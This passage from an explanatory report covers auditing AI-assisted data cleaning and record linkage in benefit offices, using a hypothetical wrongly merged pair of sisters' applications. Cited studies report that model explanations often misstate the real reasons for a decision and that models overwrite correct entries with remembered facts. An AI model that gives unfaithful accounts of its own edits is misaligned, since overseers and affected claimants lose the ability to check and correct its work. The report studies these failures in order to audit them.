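The Act leaves out much data cleaning. It generally does not cover an agency's search for duplicates in its own files, or matching done for research that cannot affect decisions about individuals. It also does not cover a state that compares only its own databases, as Telangana did. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. Lawyers still dispute whether the expanded SAVE has the agreement the Act requires.

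In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. The duties to verify and notify remained in place, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But each agency head must carry out the order and also appoints the board that approves the agency's matching agreements.

### What the person affected can do

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk systems. The table compares the main rights under each law when it applies.

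| | EU AI Act | GDPR | US matching statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the edit | Notice that the agency uses a high-risk system, and an explanation of a decision on request | A copy of the data on request, and information about the logic of an automated decision | Notice of the findings before the agency acts |
| Replying | No right to reply | A right to challenge an automated decision, often after it takes effect | Usually 30 days to respond before the agency acts |
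| Getting a correction | No separate right | Yes, normally within a month | Through the Privacy Act, which the statute amended |

If a system is exempt, the person loses everything listed in the AI Act column. The American statute best protects the people it covers, because the agency has to contact them before it acts. But its matching rules would not help an American in Ema's position, because Ema's application and her sister's were in the same agency's file.

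Under the GDPR, Ema could have the two applications separated, but she would first have to find out that the office had merged them. If she phoned to ask why she had heard nothing, a clerk might look up the merged record and tell her that the office had already approved her claim.

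## How a model's edits can be recorded and audited

When Ema Novak phones about her unemployment claim, the clerk sees one approved application in her sister's name. To find the mistake, the clerk needs an edit record, an entry that shows the office once held two applications and why it now holds one.

*From OCR to Analysis* (2026) proposes a short record for corrections to scanned texts. The record stores the original and corrected text, the type of edit, whether a rule, a model or a person made it, and optionally a confidence score and review status. In one example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74 and nobody approves the change. Anyone who later finds Madison in a list of names can trace it to that edit. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, adds fields for the evidence, the rule and the action. The action can be to change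 a value, flag it or leave it alone.

A full record of the Novak merge might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old value | Applications 1041 (Eva Novak) and 1042 (Ema Novak), both open |
| New value | Application 1041 open, 1042 closed as a duplicate |
| Evidence for | Same surname, birth date, address and former employer |
| Evidence against | First names differ by one letter; bank accounts differ |
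| Rule | Merge forms that agree on surname, birth date and address if the first names differ by at most one letter |
| Confidence | 96%, stated by the model, never tested on known cases |
| Alternatives rejected | Two people, such as twins; referral to a caseworker |
| Model and prompt | Model version, full prompt, settings, date and time |
| Reviewer | None |

The clerk could see at once that the bank accounts differ and that nobody checked the merge. The clerk could also see from the rule that the Novaks may not be the only victims, since it would merge the records of any twins with similar names who live together. The office can search for every merge made under that rule.

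Harron, Doidge and Goldstein (2020), in *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies*, similarly recommend that whoever links the data pass on the match weights and the other candidate matches, especially when the best match scored only slightly higher than the next.

If the model worked from a loose instruction to remove duplicates, the rule field should contain "none", since any rule the model writes afterwards is a guess about its own behaviour. The software that saves the file should fill in the old and new values by comparing the two versions, because a model won't report a change it made by accident, such as typing £210 for £120.

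### Undoing a merge

The edit record is of little use to Ema if the office has deleted her form. It is safest to leave both forms unchanged and store the merge in a separate table, which assigns applications 1041 and 1042 to the same person number. The office can then undo the merge by giving 1042 a new person number.

Information that arrives after the merge needs the same care. Suppose one of the sisters phones in the third week to report a new job. If the office records the job only under the shared person number, nobody can later tell whose benefit should stop. The office also has to record which application the caller quoted.

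The office must also reopen any decision it based on the merged record, and add a manual override like Splink's to keep the two apart.

### A stated reason and a rule

If the model is asked to explain the merge, its answer might be that "Ema" looked like a typing error for "Eva". That is plausible, but the model may have merged the forms for another reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical terms that models cited had influenced their answers to clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the symptoms they cited had done so, compared with 31.8% of the anatomical terms.

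*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a related test that changes one detail and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions it. In one example, somebody stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the researchers insert the word "secretly". If the model's judgment of that person changes, its explanation should mention the secrecy. As with the Joneses' birth dates, an office could change "Ema" to "Robert" and see whether the model still merges the forms.

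Asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. A model questioned later may therefore not make the same decision again.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It judges explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and finds that they do. Both findings can be true, because an explanation may help predict what the model usually does and still be wrong in the Novaks' case. The explanation belongs in the edit record, labelled as the model's own statement.

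A written rule is stronger evidence because anyone can run it on the two forms and get the same merge. They can also run it on all the other forms to see who else it affects.

### A model that writes the rules

TabClean (Wang, Su and colleagues, June 2026) uses language models to write cleaning rules instead of editing the table directly. A person first corrects a sample of rows, which takes one to two hours. The models use this sample to write a Python program. Each rule in it has a guard, a condition that a cell must meet before the program may change it. TabClean runs the program on the sample, sends the mistakes back to the models for another attempt, and keeps the version that scores best. That version then cleans the whole table without a language model.

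One rule for a table of 200,000 tax records changes a rate of "7.0" to "7". It applies only when a value consists of digits, a decimal point and then only zeros, so a reader can confirm in a minute that it leaves a rate of 1.95 unchanged.

Cleaning the tax table with TabClean cost eight cents in model fees. IterClean, which uses a language model to find and repair errors directly, cost $93.49 on the same table, and only 3% of its changes were correct. TabClean had the best F1 on five of six tables. The exception was a table of hospitals, where it scored 0.87 against IterClean's 0.95, probably because it leaves a damaged name or address alone unless something in the table supports a correction.

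| | Model edits the cells | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer reads | Every changed cell | The rules and a sample of results |
| Second run on the same file | May differ | Identical |
| Typical mistake | A wrong value in an unexpected place | A bad rule applied to the whole column |
| Better suited to | Free text and one-off oddities | Errors that recur in a pattern |

### What the program leaves unsaid

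Another rule in the tax program removes zeros from the start of ZIP codes, so that 00627 becomes 627. ZIP codes have five digits, and those in Puerto Rico and much of the Northeast begin with a zero, so the rule damages valid codes. The corrected sample omitted these zeros, which led the models to write the rule and the test to count its changes as correct. The test reported no false changes among 118,150 repairs.

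Anyone who knows ZIP codes can read the rule and object to it, which would be much harder if a model had changed the cells one by one. But the judgment that 627 was the right form came from the sample, and the program doesn't show who made it or why.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, found a larger example in a table of medical articles that researchers often use to test cleaning software. A spreadsheet had converted some of the dates and page numbers in the supposedly correct version of the table. TabClean received credit for 461 repairs, of which 434 (94%) reproduced the date conversion. A correction that agreed with the medical database PubMed received no credit.

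A program shows which values it changes, what it changes them to, and any threshold or order of sources it applies. It shows less about the people affected. One of TabClean's standard methods replaces a value that disagrees with the majority of its group. That makes sense if nine rows put Leeds in England and one puts it in Scotland. But if a benefits file lists three members of a family at one address and a daughter at another, the same line of code could replace the daughter's address with the family's, even if she has moved out. The cells that a program skips are also easy to overlook. If no rule covers Elizabeth Jones's blank June earnings, they stay blank, and the payment software may read them as zero.

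A consistent file may still be incorrect. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) describes a system that made 10,146 of 10,158 contradictory household survey records consistent, and says that the quality of the new values needs to be assessed separately. Software can make a record of a married five-year-old consistent by changing either the age or the marital status, but perhaps only one of those changes would be correct.

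### A test of safeguards

In an August 2026 experiment, Fadlallah tested which safeguards help when nobody has a correct version of the file. The experiment compared seven configurations on credit, health and radiation-monitoring data. Each configuration ran three times on each original dataset and three times on a version with about 30 planted errors, for a total of 126 runs. The table shows the results for the planted errors. The first two configurations are baselines. Each configuration from the fourth row down adds to the one above it.

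| Configuration | F1 for finding errors | Repairs with the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees column names and a few rows | 0.013 | 0% |
| Fixed checks, no language model | 0.561 | 0% |
| Model sees summary statistics | 0.307 | 0% |
| Model can run checks in Python | 0.402 | 2.8% |
| Model can look up reference documents | 0.407 | 0% |
| Software ranks the documents and checks citations | 0.376 | 0% |
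| Model must follow a cautious repair policy | 0.421 | No repairs made |

The fixed checks found the most errors, at almost no cost. They were no better at correcting errors, and 23% of their proposed repairs were unsafe or unnecessary. The most cautious version made no harmful changes because it made no changes at all. The version before it also made no harmful changes, so the experiment does not show that the policy improved safety.

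Citing evidence was not much of a safeguard either. Fadlallah measured the word overlap between each decision and the evidence it cited, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two versions with citation checks scored about 0.04. Word overlap is a crude measure, but an edit record can still cite a source that does not support the edit, so a reviewer should open some of the sources.

All the language-model versions used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, which was given at most ten rows of each file. A stronger model would probably find more errors. The result is a good reason to run fixed checks first, since they take little compute, but it doesn't show that language models can't find errors.

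### Checking against known answers

Linkage teams often report a match rate, the share of records for which they found a match. This rate doesn't measure whether the matches are right. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) examined 119 links that a commercial vendor had made between survey respondents' devices and voter records. In only 21.8% of these links did the voter record agree with the respondent's own answers on both gender and age bracket. Wrong ages in the voter file may explain some of the disagreements but are unlikely to explain most of them.

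A better method is to run the software on records for which someone already knows the answer. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test of software that links English babies' hospital records to their mothers'. Fifteen maternity units had stored the mother's and baby's NHS numbers on one record, which showed which baby belonged to which mother. Among 72,817 babies, the software missed 297 matches (0.4%) and linked 636 babies to the wrong mother (0.9% of its links). Twins and other multiple births made up 2.7% of the correct matches and 19.7% of the false ones.

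The software left a larger share of babies unmatched nationally than in the fifteen units, so those units probably kept better records than most, as sources with known answers tend to do.

Sometimes an agency knows only that certain people should or should not have a match. A 2020 article by Harron and colleagues describes a study that linked prisoners to a register of deaths. Of 311 prisoners known to have died, the software found 275 in the register. Of 7,558 known to be alive, it matched 23 to somebody's death record. At that rate of 0.3%, a check on a million living pensioners would wrongly match about 3,000 of them to a death record.

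If no such records exist, a person can check a random sample of merges. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all merges were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no mistakes therefore makes an error rate much above 1% unlikely, but in a million merges, a 1% error rate would still mean 10,000 wrong ones.

The sample is much less informative about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the records accounts for about six of the 300 merges. Even if 39% of that group's merges were wrong, the reviewer would have a 5% chance of finding no mistake in six (0.61⁶). To get the same assurance for this group as for the whole file, the reviewer needs to check 300 merges from that group. A random sample would have to contain about 15,000 merges to include that many, so the agency should draw a separate sample from each group it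 is worried about.

None of these checks would reveal a missed match, because the sample contains only merges. To find missed matches, the reviewer has to look at pairs the software left apart, particularly those it scored as unlikely to match. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) used Splink to score 478,307 pairs of historical records already known to match or not. In one band of about 53,000 pairs, Splink gave an average match probability of 2%, but 71% of the pairs were true matches. With a threshold of 50%, Splink would have missed all of these nearly 38,000 matches.

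### Comparing linked with unlinked records

An agency that doesn't know which records truly match can still compare matched records with unmatched ones. In the births study, length of pregnancy was missing for 12.2% of the correctly matched babies and 79.5% of those the software failed to match. White babies made up 68.0% of the correct matches and 55.6% of the missed ones. These differences suggest which details staff should record better and which groups' results to distrust.

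The comparison makes sense only if every record should have a match, as every baby has a mother. It also cannot detect false matches, so it would count all 636 babies linked to the wrong mother as successfully linked.

### Rerunning with other choices

A rerun audit repeats the cleaning with other defensible choices. Harron and colleagues linked the same births using a looser match threshold, a stricter one, and rules that required exact agreement. In the known answers, Black and white mothers had no real difference in recorded risk factors at delivery (an odds ratio of 0.98). The looser threshold gave 0.97 and the stricter one 0.89. The exact rules missed half of all matches and gave 0.80, which was statistically significant, so a researcher who used only those rules could have published a difference that does not exist.

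A benefits office should measure the effect of its cleaning choices by counting the people whose results change, rather than by using odds ratios. Suppose it has two defensible match thresholds, two ways to treat blank earnings and two orders of precedence between sources, and it runs 1,000 claims through all eight combinations. If 940 claimants get the same result every time, the office doesn't need to settle those choices for them. A caseworker should review the other 60, and the office should look at who they are. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) gives a method for measuring which choices change the results most, including choices that are harmless on average but do serious damage in rare combinations.

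Language models complicate the count because their answers can change when nobody has changed the instructions, as the experiments with AI analysts showed. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, shows how misleading a count can be without a baseline. Hiding some people's race and sex changed the method that an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, which sounds alarming. But repeating the audit with all the information and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. (The repeats also drew different rows of data, so not all of this was randomness in the software.)

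The office should therefore run the model twice with the same settings before it varies anything. If 30 of the 1,000 results change on an identical run and 50 change when the office reverses the order of sources, the order probably accounts for about 20 of those 50 changes. The 30 changes between identical runs are also a problem, because those claimants' benefits depend on which run the office happened to keep.

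### Swapping the names

A model may also use what it remembers about a name instead of what the file contains. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the names in familiar tables with invented ones and keeping the errors in the same places. On a table of US hospitals, the repair score of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 0.88 to 0.16 when the names became meaningless syllables. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because nobody could work out an invented hospital's postcode.

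The film data give a fairer test. In 190 rows, the cell for the year contained three consecutive years, and the right one was usually the middle one. Replacing the real titles with invented ones did not alter these cells, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 18%. It had apparently been recalling when each film came out. A model probably can't recall facts about benefit claimants either, so an agency should discount its scores on tables of famous things.

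A model can also overwrite a correct entry with information from its training data. When a table listed the wrong directors for well-known films, commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these entries to the real director if told only to clean the table, and 0% to 40% if explicitly told to rely on it. A model whose training data included a hospital's old address could undo a correct update in the same way.

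*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) replaces names with codes and compares the result with an ordinary run. In a task that ranked genes as targets for cancer drugs, masking changed 16% of the top 20 choices. A gene called KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth as "Gene_088". When the name was visible, the model justified its choice by mentioning existing drugs, which were not in the data. The 16% should be compared with how much the choices change when the unmasked prompt is simply rerun. Masking can fail because other columns may reveal the same information as the name. KRAS is recognizable from how often it mutates in bowel cancer, and a claimant's postcode and first language may indicate their ethnicity.

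An office can't mask names if the model needs them to match records. But names shouldn't affect the model's estimates of missing earnings. To test this, the office could change Elizabeth Jones's name to a Pakistani or Polish one, leave the rest of her record the same, and see whether the estimate of her June earnings changes. If the office makes the same kind of swap for many people and most of their estimates fall, the model is using the name.

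To test how the model matches records, the office can replace a pair of names with another pair that differs by the same number of letters. A change in the model's answer is not always an error, because sharing a common name is weaker evidence that two records belong to the same person than sharing a rare one.

### A letter Ema could answer

An office can learn from these audits how often it is wrong, but Ema is the person most likely to know that she and Eva are different people. The office could write to her before closing her application.

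> You applied for unemployment benefit on 12 May (application 1042). We have another application with the same surname, date of birth and address. Our computer system suggested that one person sent both. No member of staff has decided this yet. If you applied only once, please phone us or return the slip below by 9 June. You do not need to send any documents. We will keep working on both applications until then.

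The letter contains only details Ema gave the office herself, so it would not expose a stranger's data if the two applicants were unrelated. She can answer its question from memory, unlike HMRC's 73 questions about travel. The office has to send the letter to the contact details on the original forms, because after a merge the surviving record may contain only Eva's. The office should try the letter on a few claimants first.

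A language model could write these letters, but it should not work out the reasons for them. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) compared the two jobs on 260 simulated faults in monitoring data from machines. Fixed rules identified the cause in 90% of cases, compared with 47% to 59% for four language models. When the rules supplied the cause and the models only put it into words, their explanations never contradicted it, but the author judged that 4 of 50 were not faithful to the evidence. For a letter that could stop someone's income, a fixed template with blanks for the details is probably safer.

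### What all this costs

A log that keeps every old value also keeps information that people wanted removed. It might hold a transgender claimant's former name, or the old address of a woman who moved away from a violent partner. Logged prompts may also contain complete copies of applicants' forms. An office can reduce the risk by storing a reference to the original form instead of another copy, and by giving only the staff who handle disputes access to the log. It can also delete old entries, but it must keep each one for as long as someone can challenge the edit.

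A log of the model's edits doesn't need a full entry for every cell. If a program removes spaces from 10,000 postcodes, one entry with the rule and a list of the affected records is enough. Each merge, estimated earnings figure and choice between sources should have its own entry.

People's time is the larger expense. Lam and colleagues compared a plan to review 109,479 pairs of records with a smaller one for 34,263. At one minute a pair, which is optimistic for difficult cases, the plans would take about 1,825 and 571 hours. The smaller plan was still accurate for the highest-scoring pairs, but its estimate of the overall share of true matches was off by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the larger plan. Both plans concentrated on ambiguous records. A simple random sample of 34,000 pairs would usually be within about half a point, so an office that wants an overall error rate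 should draw a random sample separate from the one it uses to study hard cases.

Those figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If a tired reviewer overlooks half of the wrong merges, finding none in 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 2%, not 1%. The office can measure this by mixing in some merges it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who sees thousands of obvious duplicates may start approving everything, as experts in Anthropic's trial tended to follow the agent's choice. The office can reduce the tedium by sending reviewers only the cases where the answer would change a payment.

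Waiting for replies also costs money. If the model's 96% figure is right, 96 of every 100 suspected duplicates are duplicates, and paying all 100 for four weeks while the office checks means 96 surplus payments. Closing all 100 immediately leaves four people with no income for at least that long. Waiting does less harm only if leaving a real applicant unpaid is more than 24 times as bad as paying a duplicate for the same period. Phoning all 100 applicants on the day the model flags them would take a few hours and settle many of the cases before the first payment was due.
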